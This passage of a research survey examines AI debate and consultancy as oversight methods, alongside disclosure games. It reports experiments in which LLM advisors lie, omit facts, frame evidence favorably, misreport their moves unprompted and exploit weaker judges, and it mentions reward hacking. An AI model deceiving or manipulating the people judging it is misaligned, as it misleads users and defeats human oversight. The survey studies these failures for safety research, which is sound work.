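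Each side now does best by being honest, whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can reduce the work much below ρᵈ if it treats human judgment as a black box. To do better, a protocol would need some knowledge of how people's judgments relate to one another.

Bob's method doesn't depend on knowing where the lie is, so a judge with enough time could pick the smaller claims at random herself and reject any argument that was too sensitive. She could apply the same policy to the contract. Suppose the hospital needs at least 9,500 compliant clauses, but she considers only claims that at least 9,700 comply. If fewer than 9,500 actually complied, the AI would have to misreport more than 200 clauses, and 150 random checks of the clauses it calls compliant would expose the lie about 96% of the time. However, she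 would also turn away a contract with 9,600 compliant clauses, which the hospital should have signed.

Li and colleagues note that the robustness condition used by Chen and colleagues is a special case of theirs, but that neither method covers everything the other does. The single-prover protocols need a complete procedure for reaching the answer, fixed in advance, such as "Have a lawyer rule on every clause and count the results." The officer may not be able to write one down for a question like "Is this contract good for the hospital?" In a debate, Alice can propose how to break up the question as she goes along, provided people can judge whether each division makes sense. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single prover could ever handle tasks that the judge doesn't know how to describe.

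All these guarantees concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that an advisor can often win with any of several sets of accurate statements, so it can choose the set that also influences what the judge believes about other matters.

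## Tests with AI advisors: consultancy and debate

The proofs about debate assume that both sides argue well and that the judge can settle the last point in dispute. In practice, debaters miss evidence and judges misread it. Researchers have measured in experiments how much these mistakes matter, first with people as advisors and then with language models.

### Hidden stories and checked quotations

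Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to serve as both judges and advisors in their experiment with science fiction stories. In some sessions OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human advisors, but the judges were always people.

| Advisors | Sessions | Correct decisions | Average rounds | New quotation as share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 27% |
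| One person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 40% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 11% |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 18% |

With human advisors, judges were significantly more accurate in debate than in consultancy. With GPT-4, there was no significant difference.

The quotations in these sessions come close to the verifiable messages of the disclosure game, because the software certified them and nobody could invent one. But a quotation proves only that the story contains those words. Suppose an advisor quotes "Hale sealed the airlock" to show that Hale is the murderer. The next page may explain that Hale was saving the ship. The advisor's claim that the sentence proves murder is cheap talk. Most of what the judges read was also cheap talk.

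An opponent can answer that claim by quoting the next page. Michael and colleagues think consultants quoted more than debaters because a consultant's claims have little credibility without evidence, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it. Lipman and Seppi's rule, "believe unless refuted", relies on the same inference.

Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the debater with the right answer didn't present important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other.

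GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. It also quoted little and often repeated itself. These results are a poor guide to the much more capable models of 2026.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same kind of hidden stories to test AI debaters of different strengths, with both AI models and people as judges. They found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes.

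### Problems the judge can see in full

In all these sessions the advisors had read something that the judge hadn't. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps when the advisors are simply more capable than the judge. They used AI models as both advisors and judges, and most of the judges were weaker than the advisors. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, only the advisors could read the source article, and a tool checked whether their quotes appeared in it. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the advisors saw.

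Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a harder test, letting the judge answer alone. On the hidden-article tasks, judges with a debate did better than judges alone without the article, but no better than judges alone with it. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Much of debate's benefit therefore seems to come from showing the judge hidden passages, as an opponent does in the disclosure game.

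A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), shows when an opponent helps with a problem the judge can already see. It used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. One AI, the proposer, gave a solution and argued for it. In debate, a second copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

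They scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well the judge identifies incorrect ones. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of 43%, because the judge never identifies an incorrect solution.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic, in points | Judge did its own checking: without critic | With critic |
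|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge tested the critic's objections. Judges in these pairings approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking the solution. These conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The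 first pairing's gain also fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt.

The fall in checking resembles how buyers became less cautious when sellers competed. Adding a critic has a downside if it leads the judge to stop checking.

Nearly all the benefit of a critic came from the opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts. In the first pairing, adding a second consultant who argued for the same side, instead of a critic, made no significant difference, as theory predicts for two advisors who want the same thing.

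People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The experimenters balanced each group so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic. There was no hidden text, and each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then chose again.

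Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 58%, a significant gain, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 51% to 49%. But the debate group started lower and so had more mistakes to correct. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and the final nine-point gap could easily arise by chance in groups that small. So the evidence that debate corrected people's beliefs is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

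The AI judges could often answer correctly without advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time on its own and 90% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79% after debate, but this drop was not statistically significant. Its drop after consultancy, from 84% to 77%, was significant. A much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48% after debate. When a judge can already answer most questions, persuasive arguments for the wrong side can easily lower its accuracy.

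Nearly all these advisors were general-purpose models following a prompt, not trained to persuade a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* mentions two 2026 experiments that used debate as a training method. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. In the other, it improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

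### Which side the consultant argues

Debate's advantage over consultancy depends partly on how the experimenter sets up the consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right only 50% of the time, while many real advisors are right far more often.

Their figures show how much this matters. Judges were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. Since their overall accuracy was 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when it defended the right one. If a consultant defends the right answer in a share h of cases and judges respond in the same way, their accuracy is

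60% + 28% × h.

This gives 74% when h is one half. When h is about 86%, it gives 84%, the same as judges achieved in debate. At that point, a judge could do slightly better than in either set-up by accepting whatever the consultant said.

In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. They also tested open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it. Judges caught a wrong choice much more often than in open consultancy, but they were slightly less accurate when the choice was right, because the opponent sometimes talked them out of it.

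Whether an opponent improves accuracy overall then depends on how often the first advisor is wrong. Suppose an opponent raises the judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the advisor is wrong and lowers it by 3 percentage points when the advisor is right. The opponent improves overall accuracy only if the advisor is wrong in more than 3/23 of cases, or about 13%.

Recchia and colleagues tested people who knew that their advisor was usually right. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half first read the AI's arguments for both answers, and the rest went straight to a conversation with it. Reading both sides didn't help overall, but it did help when the AI was wrong. In the second study, participants researched the AI's answers online, some with guidance from the AI. Both groups became more confident in its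 answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare any method of oversight with deferring to the AI. They also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the AI for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the advantage of working with the AI may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring when they didn't. That strategy would help less as AI systems come to know more than their users.

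Open consultancy represents an assistant that tries to be right but sometimes makes mistakes, and it measures whether the judge notices them. Assigned consultancy represents an advisor like the manufacturer's AI, which recommends the ventilator to the purchasing officer whatever the file contains. If half of all ventilators are unsafe, such an AI recommends an unsafe one half the time, and the important figure is how often it persuades the officer in those cases.

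Even open consultancy may underestimate a determined advisor. Fabien Roger, who introduced the idea in 2024, had in mind an AI trained on how convincing the judge found its case. Recchia and colleagues note that they and Kenton's team both left out that training and still found open consultancy difficult to beat. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy to the assigned version because a model may argue poorly for an answer it would never have chosen, as GPT-4 did in 2023, so the assigned version doesn't reliably measure what a committed advocate could do.

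Neither version tests unraveling. Assigned consultancy could produce it if every story contained a passage that settled the question. A consultant with the right answer would quote that passage, so the judge could reject any consultant who didn't, without needing an opponent. But Michael and colleagues excluded questions that a sentence or two would settle. When the judge saw no decisive passage, she couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding one or the story had none.

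The experimenters also recorded which answer the judge chose, but not what she concluded from missing evidence. Consultants had to argue, so none could test her response to silence. An open consultant usually believes its own answer, so it has less to hide. When the judge can see the whole problem, the consultant has no private evidence to disclose.

### Language models in disclosure games

A few experiments come closer to the disclosure game. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), an AI advisor knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It can state each fact truthfully, misstate it or leave it out. An AI judge can check half of the facts, at a cost and up to a limit, and then estimates all of the facts. Five models played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing.

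In one comparison, Mahmud and colleagues varied what the judge could verify, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the advisor and GPT-5-mini as the judge. When the judge could check nothing, the advisor lied and exaggerated freely. When the judge automatically learned the truth about every fact the advisor mentioned, the advisor largely stopped lying and instead mentioned only the favorable facts. The judge's estimates were most accurate in this version, even though the advisor hid more.

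The judges' response to omissions is harder to interpret. Mahmud and colleagues scored each judge by how far below average it assumed the omitted facts to be, weighted by their importance. A naive judge assumes they are average and scores 0. With 24 facts, advisors omitted at least half of them by weight, yet Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini all scored between −0.02 and 0 as judges. With 12 facts, all five judges were slightly pessimistic, scoring between 0.03 and 0.10. They did penalize Gemini 3 Flash, the advisor that omitted the most.

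In the comparison between Grok and GPT-5-mini, the judge's estimates of missing facts were also less pessimistic when disclosure was fully verifiable than when the judge could verify less. Unraveling would require them to be more pessimistic, since silence is most suspicious when the advisor could easily have proved good news. This looks like the naivety that Jin and colleagues found in people, but it may not be a mistake here. The advisor was penalized for every claim it made, and its goal included having the judge estimate some facts accurately, so an omission might mean only that a fact wasn't worth the penalty for mentioning it. Mahmud and colleagues report removing this penalty for the cheap-talk version, but not for the one with full verification.

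An AI advisor with no stake in the decision seems much less likely to omit information. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations three favorable and three adverse facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and asked for a short summary. Each configuration summarized 160 such scenarios twice, once as a neutral assistant and once on behalf of an institution that wanted people to say yes.

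The institution's goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The largest effect, for Llama 3.1 8B, was equivalent to omitting one more adverse fact in about one of every 11 scenarios. But all 12 configurations moved favorable facts earlier and described the evidence in more favorable terms, such as calling a maximum cost "just $8,900". A judge who treated omissions as bad news would have found almost none to interpret. The distortion was in the wording, which the basic disclosure game leaves out.

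Experiments without verification also suggest that models often reveal more than their interests require. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, in which a biased advisor should report only a rough range. The models usually stated the true number plus the amount of their bias, so a judge who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many ranges the theory prescribes, the reasoning models often produced the correct ones, so they were able to be strategically vague but rarely tried to be without a hint.

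*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found a similar openness in a party game where players must identify an impostor without giving away a secret word. The models identified the impostor but revealed so much that the impostor could work out the word.

This openness can vary with the situation. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models send a message about their own move in simple two-player games. All 18 misreported their move in at least some conditions without being told to deceive, generally more often when it benefited them. Models that reasoned better tended to misreport more. A supplier that trained an AI to increase sales would reward the same behavior.

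Research on AI judges mostly concerns the evidence they see. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The larger models updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. But the evidence came from a fixed script and the models eventually saw all of it, so they had no reason to account for missing evidence.

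*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) is more relevant to selection. It studies AI fact-checkers that could give a verdict for mixed evidence, including claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression. The fact-checkers used this verdict too rarely, even though their instructions explicitly described cherry-picking. They were also given the missing context, which the hospital's officer would not have.

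No one seems to have run the direct test yet, in which language models would play the plain numbers game from the experiments with people. It would measure how often an AI advisor with a 2 discloses it, and what an AI judge guesses after silence. Models have probably been trained on textbooks that contain the unraveling argument, so the experimenter would have to check that a judge that guesses 1 in a familiar game also notices a missing safety report. The advisor would need training that rewards it when the judge guesses high, because a model that only follows a prompt may disclose its 2 by default.
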